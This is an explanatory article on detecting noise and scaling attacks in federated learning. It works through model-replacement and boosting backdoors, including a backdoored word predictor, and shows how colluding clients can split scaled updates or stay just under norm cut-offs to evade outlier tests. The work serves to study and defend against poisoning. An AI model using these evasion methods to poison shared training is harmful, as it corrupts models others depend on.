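# Detecting noise and scaling attacks in federated learning by outlier tests on client updates

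## Federated averaging and what the server can measure

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data held by many parties, without any of them sharing their data. Each party, called a client, trains the model on its own data and sends the updated model to a central server, which averages the clients' models into a new shared model. The clients may be phones training a model to predict the next typed word, or hospitals and companies with private records. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) named the method and introduced its standard algorithm.

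The server has no access to the clients' data or training. It receives only a list of numbers from each client, and a client that is faulty or controlled by an attacker can send any numbers. It could crudely send random noise, or a result scaled up so much that it outweighs the others. An obvious defence is to compare the clients' results and discard statistical outliers. Researchers disagree about how effective this defence can be, mainly because an attacker can also keep every number within the normal range of variation among honest clients.

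### One round of averaging

Training proceeds in rounds, and each round has four steps.

1. The server picks a random set of n clients and sends each of them the current model, a vector w of d parameters.
2. Each client splits its data into small batches and, batch by batch, nudges the parameters in the direction that reduces the model's error. It may pass over its data several times.
3. Each client i sends back its update u_i: the new parameters minus the ones it received.
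4. The server averages the updates and adds the average to the model, so that w becomes w + (u_1 + … + u_n)/n.

McMahan and colleagues have the clients return whole models, which the server averages, weighting each by the size of the client's dataset. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018) uses the differences between the new models and the old one, as in step 3. With the same weights, both methods give the same result, because the average of the new models is the old model plus the average change.

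How often the server receives updates from the same client depends on the type of system. *XFED* (Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan, 2026) distinguishes cross-device systems, in which a small subset of up to millions of phones takes part in each round, from cross-silo systems, in which tens to hundreds of organisations all take part in every round. In a cross-device system, a phone may never take part again, so the server may have only information from the current round to use.

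Averaging gives each client a share of 1/n in the result, which looks like a safeguard and is none. Suppose a hostile client wants the average to equal some vector U of its choosing, and let S be the sum of the other n − 1 updates. It sends nU − S, and the server computes

(S + nU − S) / n = U.

Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, prove this for every weighted sum with non-zero weights, so weighting by dataset size does not help. An attacker must know S to hit U exactly, but can do damage without it, because a client that adds nv to its honest update moves the average by v, whatever the others send. To shift the average of 51 clients by a length of 1, a lone client has to add a vector of length 51, which a server that looks at individual updates can hardly miss.

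### Honest and Byzantine clients

An honest client follows the protocol, while a Byzantine client may send anything. The term "Byzantine" comes from distributed computing research, where it covers arbitrary failures, whatever their cause. *A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) lists faulty communication, numerical errors and crashed devices among the innocent causes. The server does not need to know the cause, but the difference matters in practice because a broken device does not disguise its updates as normal.

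Papers make different assumptions about how much hostile clients know. Blanchard and colleagues assume that these clients can collude and can see the server's aggregation rule and every honest update. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights* (2025) makes the same assumptions. *TinyGuard* (Mahdavi, Zamanifar and colleagues, 2026) assumes that they can coordinate but cannot see what honest clients compute, and Mouri and colleagues study attackers who cannot communicate with one another. A guarantee that holds against all-knowing attackers also holds against the weaker ones. An attack that needs such knowledge is weaker evidence about real systems than one that works without it.

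Nearly all of this work assumes that the Byzantine clients are a minority. Some such limit is unavoidable, because if half the clients or more were hostile, they could agree on a false update and pose as the normal group, and the server could not tell from the updates which group was honest. Some methods need a wider margin. Blanchard and colleagues' Krum rule, for example, selects the update closest to its neighbours and requires 2f + 2 < n, where f of the n clients are Byzantine.

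Attackers may want to ruin the model, by lowering its accuracy on all inputs or stopping training from converging, or to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only on inputs the attacker chooses while the model works normally on others. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019) gives the example of an image classifier that labels all green cars as birds. Baruch and colleagues find the first aim less interesting because the attacker gains nothing lasting and the server will notice the drop in accuracy. The first reason doesn't seem to hold for a competitor or a saboteur, but the second is right. A server that tests each new model on held-out data can detect a general loss of accuracy, but it may not detect a backdoor.

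### Quantities from a single round

Outlier tests require the server to inspect individual updates, which many systems deliberately prevent because updates leak information about the training data. Secure aggregation hides the updates behind cryptographic masks that the server can remove only from the total, so it learns the sum and, according to *DisAgg* (2026), nothing about any single update. Bagdasaryan and colleagues concluded that anomaly detection and secure aggregation were incompatible. More recent protocols reduce this conflict. *FORTA* (2025) describes schemes in which the server evaluates updates, often by the distances between them, without direct access to the parameters. Such a server can test distances but not individual parameters.

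A server with full sight of the updates can compute the following.

- The norm, or length, of an update: ‖u‖ = √(u_1² + … + u_d²), where the subscripts here run over the parameters. It measures how much change a client asks for.
- The cosine similarity of two updates: the sum of their products parameter by parameter, divided by the product of their norms. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposed, regardless of length.
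- The distance between two updates, ‖u − v‖. Its square equals ‖u‖² + ‖v‖² minus twice the sum of products, so norms and cosines together determine it.
- The mean μ_j and the standard deviation σ_j of parameter j across clients. The square of σ_j is the per-parameter variance.

Comparing every pair among 51 clients takes 1,275 distance computations over all d parameters, and this number grows with the square of the number of clients. Mahdavi and colleagues avoid pairwise comparisons by reducing each update to a short "fingerprint" made up of norms, the share of the norm in each layer, the mean, variance and skewness of the entries, and the number of entries close to zero.

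A test needs μ_j and σ_j for the honest clients, but the server does not know which clients are honest. If it computes μ_j and σ_j from all n updates, the Byzantine updates affect the result.

### A model round with 51 clients

A simple numerical example has 51 clients, 12 of them Byzantine, and a model with 10,000 parameters. The mean honest update, μ, has length 1. Each honest client sends μ plus a random deviation that is independent across clients and parameters, with σ_j = 0.01 for every parameter j.

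Twelve of 51 is 24 per cent, slightly more than the 20 per cent or so that, according to Mouri and colleagues, earlier work treats as typical for a successful attack. This share is generous to the attacker because, as they point out, 20 per cent of a million phones would be 200,000 compromised devices.

An honest update is the sum of μ, which has length 1, and a random deviation. The deviation has 10,000 entries whose squares average 0.01² = 0.0001, so its squared length, which Blanchard and colleagues write as dσ², is about 10,000 × 0.0001 = 1. A random deviation in so many dimensions is almost exactly perpendicular to μ, so by the Pythagorean theorem the whole update has length √(1 + 1) ≈ 1.41.

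Subtracting one honest update from another cancels μ and leaves two independent deviations, each of squared length 1. These are again nearly perpendicular, so the distance between the updates is also about √(1 + 1) ≈ 1.41. The two updates share only μ, so their dot product is about 1. Dividing by the product of their lengths, 1.41 × 1.41, gives a cosine of about 0.5.

So two honest clients whose updates have the same expected value end up as far from each other as each is from the starting point. Individual parameters also vary widely. A mean update of length 1 spread over 10,000 parameters has entries of typical size 0.01, the same as σ_j. For a parameter with a mean entry of that size, about one honest client in six sends a change with the opposite sign to the mean, if deviations follow a normal distribution. Averaging removes most of this variation, leaving the mean of the 39 honest updates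 only 1/√39 ≈ 0.16 from μ. But any one honest update can still be far from μ, and an attacker can use the same room to deviate.

The summary numbers, by contrast, hardly vary, because the random parts of 10,000 entries average out. With normally distributed deviations, the lengths of honest updates vary around 1.41 with a standard deviation of about 0.009. The standard deviation is about 0.010 for distances and 0.007 for cosines.

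Real updates are less regular. Spread differs from parameter to parameter, and deviations are not independent. Clients also hold different data, which can make an honest client look unusual. McMahan and colleagues stress that one phone user's data do not represent the population and that some users have far more data than others. In their algorithm, the number of local training steps grows in proportion to a client's data, so the lengths of honest updates will vary by much more than 0.009. The model therefore favors outlier tests. If an attack evades a test here, irregular data are not the reason, but a test that works here may fail with real clients.

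### Median, MAD and the robust score

An outlier test needs a centre and a unit of spread. The usual choice is the mean and the standard deviation, with any value more than 3 standard deviations from the mean flagged as an outlier. *How to Detect and Handle Outliers* (Iglewicz and Hoaglin, 1993) shows how this test fails on a set of ten numbers, eight of them between 2.1 and 2.6 and the other two 8.2 and 8.3. The two large values are obvious outliers, but they lie only 1.87 and 1.91 standard deviations from the mean because they raise both the mean and the standard deviation, an effect statisticians call masking.

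If 12 of 51 clients are Byzantine and all 12 report the same value, their z-scores cannot exceed √(39/12) ≈ 1.8, however extreme that value is. A cut-off of 3 would therefore never catch them.

The remedy is to use statistics that a minority cannot drag without limit. The median is the middle value once the values stand in order. The median absolute deviation, or MAD, is the median of the distances between the values and their median. The robust score of a value x is then

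(x − median) / (1.4826 × MAD).

Multiplying the MAD by 1.4826 gives an estimate of the standard deviation when the data are normally distributed. In a normal distribution, half the values lie within 0.6745 standard deviations of the centre, so the MAD is about 0.6745 standard deviations, and 1/0.6745 = 1.4826. For the ten numbers, the median is 2.45 and the MAD is 0.15, and the two outliers have scores of about 26.

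Iglewicz and Hoaglin suggest flagging scores beyond 3.5 in either direction. They chose this cut-off from simulations with clean, normally distributed data. At a sample size of 40, the false-alarm rate is 5 per cent with a cut-off of 3.60 and 10 per cent with a cut-off of 3.22. These rates make sense only as the share of samples with at least one false alarm, not as the share of values. Mahdavi and colleagues leave out the factor 1.4826 and typically set their threshold at 2 to 3 MADs. For normal data, 3 MADs is only about 2 standard deviations.

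Attackers can still shift the median and the MAD, although both are robust. When 12 of 51 clients report extreme values on the same side and the honest values are normally distributed, the median shifts by about 0.4 standard deviations of the honest values, and the rescaled MAD grows to about 1.5 of these standard deviations. A nominal cut-off of 3.5 then sits roughly 5.6 honest standard deviations above the honest mean. For update lengths in the model round, this raises the upper limit from about 1.44 to about 1.46, and more extreme values from the same 12 clients would not raise it further.

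Applying the same score to each parameter separately can produce false alarms. With a cut-off of 3.5, it would flag around five of the 10,000 entries in each honest update by chance. The server therefore cannot expel a client over one outlying parameter. It has to count the outlying parameters or combine all the entries into a quantity such as the norm.

### Scoring a test

A test can wrongly flag an honest client or miss a Byzantine one, and three ratios measure these errors. Precision is the share of flagged clients that are Byzantine. Recall is the share of Byzantine clients that the test flags. The false positive rate is the share of honest clients that the test flags.

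Suppose a test on the model round flags 15 clients, including all 12 Byzantine ones. Its precision is 12/15 = 0.80, its recall is 1 and its false positive rate is 3/39, or about 8 per cent. Another test flags 5 clients, 4 of them Byzantine. Its precision is also 0.80, but it leaves 8 of the 12 attackers in the average. The precision of about 0.80 that Mahdavi and colleagues report for their fingerprints means that about one flagged client in five was honest, but precision alone does not show how many attackers the test missed.

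Precision also depends on the number of attackers. A test that catches every Byzantine client and wrongly flags 5 per cent of honest ones has a precision of about 0.86 when 12 of 51 clients are Byzantine. When only one of the 51 is Byzantine, precision drops to about 0.29, and in a round without attackers every flagged client is a false positive.

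## What noise attacks and scaling attacks look like to the server

Noise attacks and scaling attacks both have simple formulas. Let h be the update that a Byzantine client would have sent as an honest client. Let ε be a vector of d independent random values, each from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation τ, or N(0, τ²) for short. The client can then send:

- ε, noise in place of an update;
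- h + ε, an honest update with noise added;
- βh, an honest update multiplied by a factor β greater than 1;
- −βh, an honest update reversed and enlarged, which pushes the model away from where honest training would take it.

### Length and direction

Noise makes an update longer. The squared norm of h + ε is

‖h‖² + 2(h·ε) + ‖ε‖²,

where h·ε is the sum of products, parameter by parameter. The last term adds up d squares that average τ² each, so it is close to dτ². The middle term averages zero and is small by comparison. Noise therefore adds about dτ² to the squared norm.

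In the model round with 51 clients and 10,000 parameters, honest updates have a squared length of 2 and a cosine of 0.5 with one another. If a client adds noise with τ = 0.05, five times the honest standard deviation σ_j = 0.01, the noise adds dτ² = 10,000 × 0.0025 = 25 to the squared length of its update. The squared length rises from 2 to 27, and the length rises from 1.41 to about 5.2.

Noise also pulls the cosine towards zero. The dot product of h + ε with another honest update v is h·v + ε·v, and the noise term again averages zero. The dot product therefore stays near 1 while the product of the lengths grows to 5.20 × 1.41 ≈ 7.35, so the cosine falls to about 0.14. Noise alone, with no honest update added, has a cosine of 0 with every honest client, give or take 0.01.

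Unlike adding noise, multiplying an update h by a positive factor β changes its length but not its cosine with another update v. The norm of βh is β‖h‖, and its dot product with v is β(h·v), so β cancels when the dot product is divided by the norms. With β = 10, the update has length 14.1 and still has a cosine of 0.5 with honest updates. If β is negative, the cosine changes sign but keeps its magnitude.

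| The client sends | Norm | Cosine with an honest client | Distance to an honest client | Visible trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest update h | 1.41 | 0.50 | 1.41 | None |
| Noise alone, τ = 0.05 | 5.00 | 0.00 | 5.20 | Too long, in an unrelated direction |
| h plus noise, τ = 0.05 | 5.20 | 0.14 | 5.20 | Too long, with weak agreement |
| 10h | 14.14 | 0.50 | 13.49 | Too long, in a normal direction |
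| −10h | 14.14 | −0.50 | 14.90 | Too long, in the opposite direction |

A norm test detects all four attacks. A cosine test detects noise and reversal but misses plain scaling, however large the factor. Pairwise distances also reveal all four, but for updates with this many coordinates they add almost no information beyond the norms, so the server can compute 51 norms instead of 1,275 distances.

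Whether a given τ is large depends on σ_j. In a model with ten million parameters, τ = 0.05 would add a length of 158 instead of 5, but the random deviations of honest clients would grow by the same factor if σ_j stayed the same.

With real updates, the server can sometimes detect noise more simply, by counting zeros. In the word-prediction model of Bagdasaryan and colleagues, 94 per cent of the parameters are word embeddings, lists of numbers that represent individual words, and a client changes only the embeddings of words that occur in its own data. Most entries of an honest update should therefore be exactly zero. Adding noise to every parameter makes practically all of these entries nonzero, but scaling doesn't change them.

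The two attacks also affect the average differently. If all 12 Byzantine clients in the model round add independent noise with τ = 0.05, much of it cancels, and the noise moves the average by √12 × 5/51 ≈ 0.34 in a random direction that changes every round. The honest step has length 1, so training gets noisier but continues. If the same 12 clients send −10h, the honest part of the average becomes (39 − 120)/51 ≈ −1.6 times μ, and the model moves backwards. Sending −3.25h is enough to cancel the honest step. Almost all of the noise is in directions that do little harm, so the noise attack does little damage for how visible it is.

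### Model replacement

An attacker planting a backdoor has another reason to scale its updates, because averaging dilutes each client's contribution. In 2018, Bagdasaryan and colleagues compared scaled updates with data poisoning, in which the attacker only adds mislabelled examples to its own training data. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, an attacker who scaled updates from 1 per cent of the clients did as well as one who poisoned the data of 20 per cent.

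Their method, model replacement, aims to make the server's next model equal to a model X that the attacker has trained itself. Suppose the system has N clients in total, of which m take part in the round, and the server computes

new model = w + (η/N)(u_1 + … + u_m).

The global learning rate η controls how far each round moves the model. With η = N/m the rule is the plain average. As with the plain average, where a client sends nU − S to make the result equal U, the attacker has to subtract the sum S of the other updates:

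u = (N/η)(X − w) − S.

The attacker cannot see S, so it omits S and sends (N/η)(X − w). The server then computes X + (η/N)S, which is the attacker's model plus the step the honest updates would have produced anyway. Late in training, the honest updates mostly cancel one another, so that step is small and leaves the backdoor in place. Early in training, the honest updates are still large and similar, and Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that backdoors inserted in the first rounds soon disappeared.

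The scaling factor γ = N/η (n/η in the paper's notation, where n counts all clients) is the inverse of the weight of one update. It was 100 in both of the paper's tasks, image classification with 100 clients and η = 1, and word prediction with about 80,000 clients and η = 800. In the model round, with plain averaging, it would be 51.

One attacker in one round raised backdoor accuracy to almost 100 per cent without reducing accuracy on the main task. The backdoor faded over the following rounds. Scaling factors well below 100 also worked, though they did not replace the model completely, and factors above 100 did not ruin the model. An attacker who does not know N or η can therefore start with a low factor and raise it from round to round until the backdoor appears.

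Scaling an update increases its norm. With a factor of 80, an update that made the word predictor complete "pasta from Astoria is" with "delicious" had a norm of 53.3, although the backdoor itself needed a change of only about 0.67. The norm also depended on the words chosen. It fell to 26.7 when the trigger ended in the rarer word "tastes" instead of "is", and rose to 89.5 when the attacker wanted the rare word "palatable" instead of "delicious".

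An attacker who controls several clients can also split the scaled update among them. Bagdasaryan and colleagues did this when the server picked several of the attacker's clients for one round, so that the parts added up to one backdoored model. In the model round, twelve clients would each need a factor of 4.25 instead of 51. If the backdoor requires a change of length 0.33, each client sends an update of length 1.4, no longer than an honest one. Unless the attacker varied them, these updates would still point in nearly the same direction, with pairwise cosines near 1, compared with 0.5 for honest pairs.

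### Explicit boosting

Bhagoji, Chakraborty and colleagues (2018) independently arrived at nearly the same method in *Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens*. Their attacker controls one client and wants the shared model to label one image of a sandal as a sneaker. The client trains on that image with the false label, obtains a small update δ, and sends λδ. If the server gives the client weight α in the average, choosing λ = 1/α makes the client's contribution αλδ equal to δ, so averaging does not shrink the update. The researchers call this explicit boosting. With ten equally weighted clients, λ was 10.

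After the third round, the shared model classified the sandal as a sneaker with high confidence, and it still learned to classify other images well. Data poisoning without boosting had no effect on the shared model, even with 1,000 copies of the mislabelled image in the client's training data.

Attackers boost their updates because averaging dilutes them, and they need less boosting when the server aggregates in another way. Against Krum, which selects one update and discards the rest, Bhagoji and colleagues boosted the malicious update by a factor of only 2, with extra training to keep it close to honest ones. Krum selected it in 26 of 40 rounds. When the server took the median of each parameter, they did not boost at all, and the attack succeeded in 11 of 14 rounds. A server that uses such a rule therefore cannot rely on unusual update length to detect an attack.

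Bhagoji and colleagues plotted histograms of the values in a malicious update and a benign one. Even under plain averaging, the malicious update was "much sparser" and had a smaller range. Boosting an update by a factor of 10 should widen its range, but it is unclear from the paper's text whether the histogram shows the malicious update before or after boosting.

The code released with the paper, *Model Poisoning Attacks*, suggests that the histogram shows the malicious update after boosting. The attack program multiplies the update by the boosting factor, 10 by default, and saves the result. The plotting program then reads the saved file for round 4 and plots it over one benign client's update. The plot's horizontal axis runs from −0.2 to 0.2, as it does in the histogram in the 2019 conference version by Bhagoji and colleagues. If this program drew the published figure, the malicious values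 had a smaller range than the benign ones even after being multiplied by 10. Boosting does not change the update's sparsity, because values of zero stay zero.

A plausible reason is the amount of training. Each benign client in this experiment trained on 6,000 images for five passes, or 300 steps at the code's default batch size. The malicious client trained on one image for five steps, according to the paper. A single image activates only part of the network, so many parameters don't change.

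This limits how well the table above represents real attacks. There, the factor β multiplies an update as long as an honest client's, but an attacker may start from a much shorter one. A server that checked only for overly long updates could have missed this attack, while one that also checked for unusual sparsity or unusually small values might have caught it. Bhagoji and colleagues considered the attack detectable by two checks. One compares the distances between updates. The other adds a single client's update to the model and measures accuracy on held-out data. On that check, the accuracy of the malicious client's model never came within 10 percentage points of the shared model's. They then built versions of the attack that were trained to pass both checks.

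### Early test attacks

The first experiments on robust aggregation used far cruder attacks. In *Generalized Byzantine-tolerant SGD*, Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2018) trained image classifiers with 20 clients, six of them Byzantine. In the "Gaussian" attack, the six sent noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 200 instead of their gradients. In the "omniscient" attack, they sent the negated sum of all the correct gradients, multiplied by 10²⁰.

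Applied to the model round, noise with standard deviation 200 has length 200 × √10,000 = 20,000, about 14,000 times the length of an honest update. The reversed sum of 14 honest updates has length 14.5 before enlargement and is about 10²¹ times as long as an honest update afterwards. In both cases, the server would have removed all six Byzantine clients if it had discarded every update more than ten times as long as the median update.

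Averaging failed under both attacks, as expected from the algebra. Under the Gaussian attack, every other rule in the experiment still produced a working model, even the medoid, which picks the update with the smallest total distance to the others and has no guarantee against Byzantine clients. Xie and colleagues attribute this to the weakness of the attack.

The omniscient attack did more damage to some rules. Taking the median of each parameter led to a bad solution, while Krum reached normal accuracy after slower training. The factor of 10²⁰ doesn't explain the median's failure, because extreme values on one side shift a median by the same amount however far out they are. When six of 20 values are at the far low end, the median falls between the fourth and fifth lowest of the 14 honest values, about 0.56σ_j below the honest mean if the honest values are normally distributed. If the honest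 gradient is small compared with σ_j, a shift of that size can give the median the opposite sign.

Xie and colleagues also simulated corruption that no client caused. They split the parameters among 20 servers and let an attacker at one server multiply each incoming number by −10²⁰ with a probability of 0.05 per cent. In the model round, that server would hold 500 parameters, and about 22 per cent of all updates would contain at least one corrupted number. Each of these updates would fail a norm test, and the server would flag clients that had sent correct updates.

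These results are weak evidence for outlier tests, because almost any test can find a vector thousands of times too long.

### Weak noise and small factors

Attackers can weaken both attacks. A client in the model round that only doubles its update sends a vector of length 2.83. One that adds noise with τ = σ_j = 0.01 raises its squared length from 2 to 3, and so its length from 1.41 to 1.73. Both lengths are still clear outliers in this round, because the standard deviation of honest lengths is only 0.6 per cent of their mean.

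Honest clients in real systems are less uniform, and the server can flag only updates that fall outside their spread. The table shows the smallest attacks that would make an update's length more than 3.5 standard deviations above the honest mean. These values apply when the server knows the honest mean and standard deviation, and the attacker starts from an update of average length.

| Standard deviation of honest lengths, relative to their mean | Smallest detectable factor β | Smallest detectable noise τ |
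|---|---|---|
| 0.6% (model round) | 1.02 | 0.3σ_j |
| 10% | 1.35 | 1.3σ_j |
| 30% | 2.05 | 2.5σ_j |
| 50% | 2.75 | 3.6σ_j |

The server can't detect noise equal to σ_j from an update's length once honest lengths vary by more than about 6 per cent, and it can't detect doubling once they vary by more than about 29 per cent. An attacker whose own data produce a short update can scale it further without being detected, since doubling an update of half the usual length gives one of ordinary length.

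Variation of this size is realistic. For their word-prediction task, Bagdasaryan and colleagues treated each Reddit user as a client and kept only users with 150 to 500 posts, with an average of 247. Each client trained on its posts twice, so the most active client took more than three times as many steps as the least active. If the length of an update grows in proportion to the number of steps, an average client that doubles its update looks like an honest client with 494 posts. If successive steps point in random directions, length grows only with the square root of the number of steps, so the longest honest update is about 1.4 times the average and a doubled update stands out. Real training lies somewhere between these cases, and differences will be wider in systems that do not filter their users.

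Unequal amounts of data mainly affect the length of updates, so they hide scaling attacks better than they hide noise attacks. The client that adds noise with τ = σ_j still has a cosine of about 0.41 with honest clients, compared with 0.5 between two honest clients. That difference is hidden only if clients have different kinds of data, which makes their updates differ in direction as well. Bagdasaryan and colleagues argue that federated learning is meant to use such clients, and that a server therefore has to accept updates that diverge widely from the rest.

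An attacker who knows the longest update the server accepts can scale its own update to exactly that length. Bagdasaryan and colleagues call this train-and-scale. The attacker trains its model X to convergence and sets γ = L/‖X − w‖, where L is the limit. In the model round, L is about 1.44, and 12 clients pushing in the same direction at that length move the average by 0.34. If honest lengths vary by 30 per cent, the same cut-off allows a length of 2.9, and those 12 clients move the average by 0.68.

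## The case for per-round outlier tests

A per-round test uses only the updates that the server already has. The server needs no clean dataset. It also needs no records of clients' past behaviour, so the test can cover a phone that takes part only once. Most of these tests take little computing time compared with training.

Per-round outlier tests can prevent large losses of accuracy. In *Achieving Byzantine-Resilient Federated Learning via Layer-Adaptive Sparsified Model Aggregation*, Xu, Zhang and Hu (2024) trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 with a quarter of the clients hostile. When those clients sent noisy updates, accuracy under plain averaging fell from 90 to 48 per cent. Accuracy was 87 per cent with a rule that trims extreme values, 85 per cent with Multi-Krum, which discards updates far from the others, and 89 per cent with their own layer-by-layer test.

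Supporters can argue that per-round tests are useful even if they miss some attackers. A hostile client can always send something close to an honest update, but it then gives up the unlimited influence it has over a plain average. Adding noise to an update or scaling it takes no skill, and a broken device can do either by accident. If a test that takes little compute stops both, there is little reason to leave it out, whatever other defences the server runs.

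### Krum and Multi-Krum

Krum scores each update by its distance to its neighbours. In *Byzantine Machine Learning*, Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026) state the rule as follows, where f is the number of Byzantine clients the server prepares for.

1. The server computes the distance between every pair of updates.
2. For each update, it finds the n − f closest updates, counting the update itself.
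3. The update's score is the average of the squared distances to them.
4. Krum returns the update with the lowest score. Multi-Krum returns the average of the m updates with the lowest scores.

An honest update has enough honest neighbours to fill its list of nearest neighbours. A malicious update far from the honest ones can have at most f − 1 other malicious updates near it, so the rest of its list must be distant honest updates.

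In the model round, with 12 Byzantine clients among 51, each list has 39 entries. An honest update is at squared distance 2 from each of the 38 other honest updates and scores (38 × 2)/39 ≈ 1.9. A client that adds noise with τ = 0.05 scores about 26, and one that sends 10h scores about 177. If all 12 attackers send the same copy of 10h, 11 of the distances on each attacker's list drop to zero, but the 27 honest entries still bring the score to 126. Multi-Krum with m = 39 then averages exactly the 39 honest updates. Their average is 0.16 away from μ, while the single honest update that Krum picks is about 1 away.

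Bareilles and colleagues measure a rule's worst case with a robustness coefficient. For the most damaging possible set of updates, it is the squared distance between the rule's output and the honest mean, divided by the average squared distance of honest updates from that mean. Plain averaging has an infinite coefficient, and no rule can get below f/(n − 2f) with f attackers among n clients, or 0.44 for 12 of 51. The paper contains the first proof that Multi-Krum's coefficient is finite. When Multi-Krum averages m = 39 updates, the paper's formulas give a value between 1.8 and 5.3, compared with 1.8 to 8.4 for Krum.

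In the model round, the squared deviations of honest updates average about 1, so Multi-Krum's output can be at most √5.3 ≈ 2.3 from the honest mean. This bound limits the damage, but it is larger than the honest step, which has length 1, so it doesn't ensure that the model moves in the right direction.

Kritharakis et al. (2025), in *Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering*, point out that Krum and Multi-Krum need to know the maximum number of malicious clients in advance. If the server underestimates that number, the defense can fail. For example, if there are 12 attackers but the server prepares for five and averages the best 46 updates, the average includes updates from at least seven attackers.

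In *Data-Efficient Unlearning-Based Backdoor Detection in Federated Learning*, Kim, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested six backdoor attacks on an image classifier trained for 100 rounds with 20 clients, four of them malicious. Under plain averaging, model replacement by scaling made the final model give the attacker's label to 99.9 per cent of images with the trigger. Multi-Krum reduced this to 0.44 per cent, close to the 0.29 per cent achieved when the server knew which clients were malicious and excluded them.

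Multi-Krum had almost no effect on the other five attacks, and 94 to 99 per cent of triggered images still got the attacker's label. It also lowered accuracy on ordinary images from 53 to 44 per cent. The attackers in this experiment did not need scaling, since a fifth of the clients sent poisoned updates in every round. Ordinary data poisoning also succeeded 99.7 per cent of the time under plain averaging. Blocking scaled updates matters more when an attacker can send updates only occasionally, as in the single-round attack by Bagdasaryan and colleagues.

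### Trimming and the median of each parameter

Two other rules, the trimmed mean and the coordinate-wise median, work on one parameter at a time. The trimmed mean sorts the clients' values for that parameter, discards a fixed share at each end and averages the rest. The coordinate-wise median keeps only the middle value. Neither rule flags suspicious clients, so precision and recall do not apply, and a client whose value is discarded for one parameter is still considered for the next.

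If all 12 Byzantine clients send a very large positive value for parameter j and the server trims 12 values at each end, it removes the 12 false values and the 12 lowest honest ones. The remaining 27 are the highest honest values, and their mean is about 0.5σ_j above the honest mean if honest values are normally distributed. The median of all clients' values is about 0.4σ_j above it. Larger false values would not change either figure. Attackers who do this for every parameter can shift the result by a length of 0.5 with the trimmed mean or 0.4 with the median, compared with an honest step of 1.

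Very large noise does less harm than such a coordinated push because the noisy values fall at both ends of the sorted list in roughly equal numbers, so they barely move the middle.

Like Krum, the trimmed mean requires the server to guess the number of attackers, although the median does not. If the server trims only five values at each end, seven of the 12 enormous values remain and ruin the mean.

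Working parameter by parameter can also catch changes that tests on whole updates miss. If a client in the model round shifts a single parameter by 10σ_j = 0.1, the squared length of its update rises from 2 to 2.01, well within the honest range. A norm test therefore misses the change, but trimming removes the shifted value.

### Norm tests and the choice of spread

A test of norms is enough to catch crude noise and scaling, provided the server measures spread in a way that attackers cannot inflate.

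The ordinary mean and standard deviation fail this condition even with one attacker. Let D be the distance of an outlier from the mean of all n values. Deviations from a mean add up to zero, so the other n − 1 deviations add up to −D, and their squares add up to at least D²/(n − 1). All the squares together therefore add up to at least

D² + D²/(n − 1) = D²n/(n − 1).

The variance s² is the sum of squares divided by n − 1, so it is at least D²n/(n − 1)². Taking square roots gives

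D/s ≤ (n − 1)/√n.

With ten clients, no value can be more than 9/√10 ≈ 2.85 standard deviations from the mean, so a rule that flags values more than three standard deviations away can never fire, however long one client's update is. Dividing the sum of squares by n instead of n − 1 raises the limit to exactly 3, but the rule flags only values above 3. The rule needs at least eleven clients to flag an update. With eleven, the limit is 3.02 when dividing by n − 1.

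Adding clients makes a lone attacker easier to detect, since its score can reach 7.0 among 51 clients. Several attackers can still hide one another, as the earlier limit of 1.8 for 12 attackers among 51 clients shows. If k of n clients send the same extreme value, each scores at most √((n − k)/k). Five attackers among 51 clients can score up to 3.03, just enough for the three-sigma rule to flag them, but six can score only 2.74. Attackers who agree on one value can therefore evade the rule once they make up a tenth of the clients.

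The same attacks stand out clearly with the median and the MAD. The table uses the update lengths from the model round, where honest updates have a length of about 1.41 and the attackers send 10h, which has a length of about 14.1.

| Attack | Score with mean and standard deviation | Score with median and rescaled MAD |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 10 clients sends 10h | 2.8 | Roughly 1,000 |
| 12 of 51 clients send 10h | 1.8 | Roughly 900 |

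The robust score also rises without limit as the false value grows, as long as the attackers remain a minority.

The exact cut-off hardly matters against scores this high. *Defending the Edge* (2025) flags clients whose spectral ratio, a measure of inflated updates, is more than 6 MADs above the median, and reports stable performance for cut-offs from 3 to 10. That is plausible for crude attacks, which exceed all of these cut-offs, but a higher cut-off lets attackers who stay just below it inflate their updates more.

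If more than half the clients report exactly the same value, the MAD is zero and the score, which divides by it, is undefined. Kim and colleagues' detector uses a MAD score but switches to the standard deviation in this case, which makes masking possible again. Setting a small fixed minimum for the MAD avoids this problem.

A server can also avoid cut-offs by ranking the clients. In *Identifying Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning via Anomaly Detection*, Mi, Sun and colleagues (2022) cut each update into fragments, such as the values of one convolution filter, and measure how far each fragment is from the mean of all fragments. They count how many of the most extreme fragments come from each client and remove the clients with the highest counts. For a single number such as the norm, an inflated standard deviation does not affect the ranking, because dividing every deviation by the same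 number leaves the order unchanged. But the server has to estimate the number of attackers, and it removes that many clients even in a round without attackers.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Against Backdoor Attacks via Alignment Checking in Model-Contrastive Federated Learning*, argue that norm tests weaken as training progresses, because updates shrink as the model converges and the gap in length between malicious and honest ones shrinks too. This is a fair objection for attackers who train normally on poisoned data, but it does not apply to scaling by a fixed factor. Ten times an honest update remains ten times as long, and the spread of honest lengths, by which the server divides, shrinks as well. Noise of fixed strength becomes easier to detect late in training.

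### Tests on separate layers

The updates to a neural network's layers can differ greatly in size, so an anomaly in a small layer may barely change the norm of the whole update. LASA, the test by Xu and colleagues, examines each layer separately.

1. In each client's update, the server sets the smallest 30 per cent of the entries to zero.
2. For each layer, it computes the norm and the share of nonzero entries that are positive.
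3. It turns both numbers into scores by subtracting the median across clients and dividing by the standard deviation.
4. It averages only the layers for which both scores are within a fixed radius of zero. A client can therefore lose one layer and keep the others.

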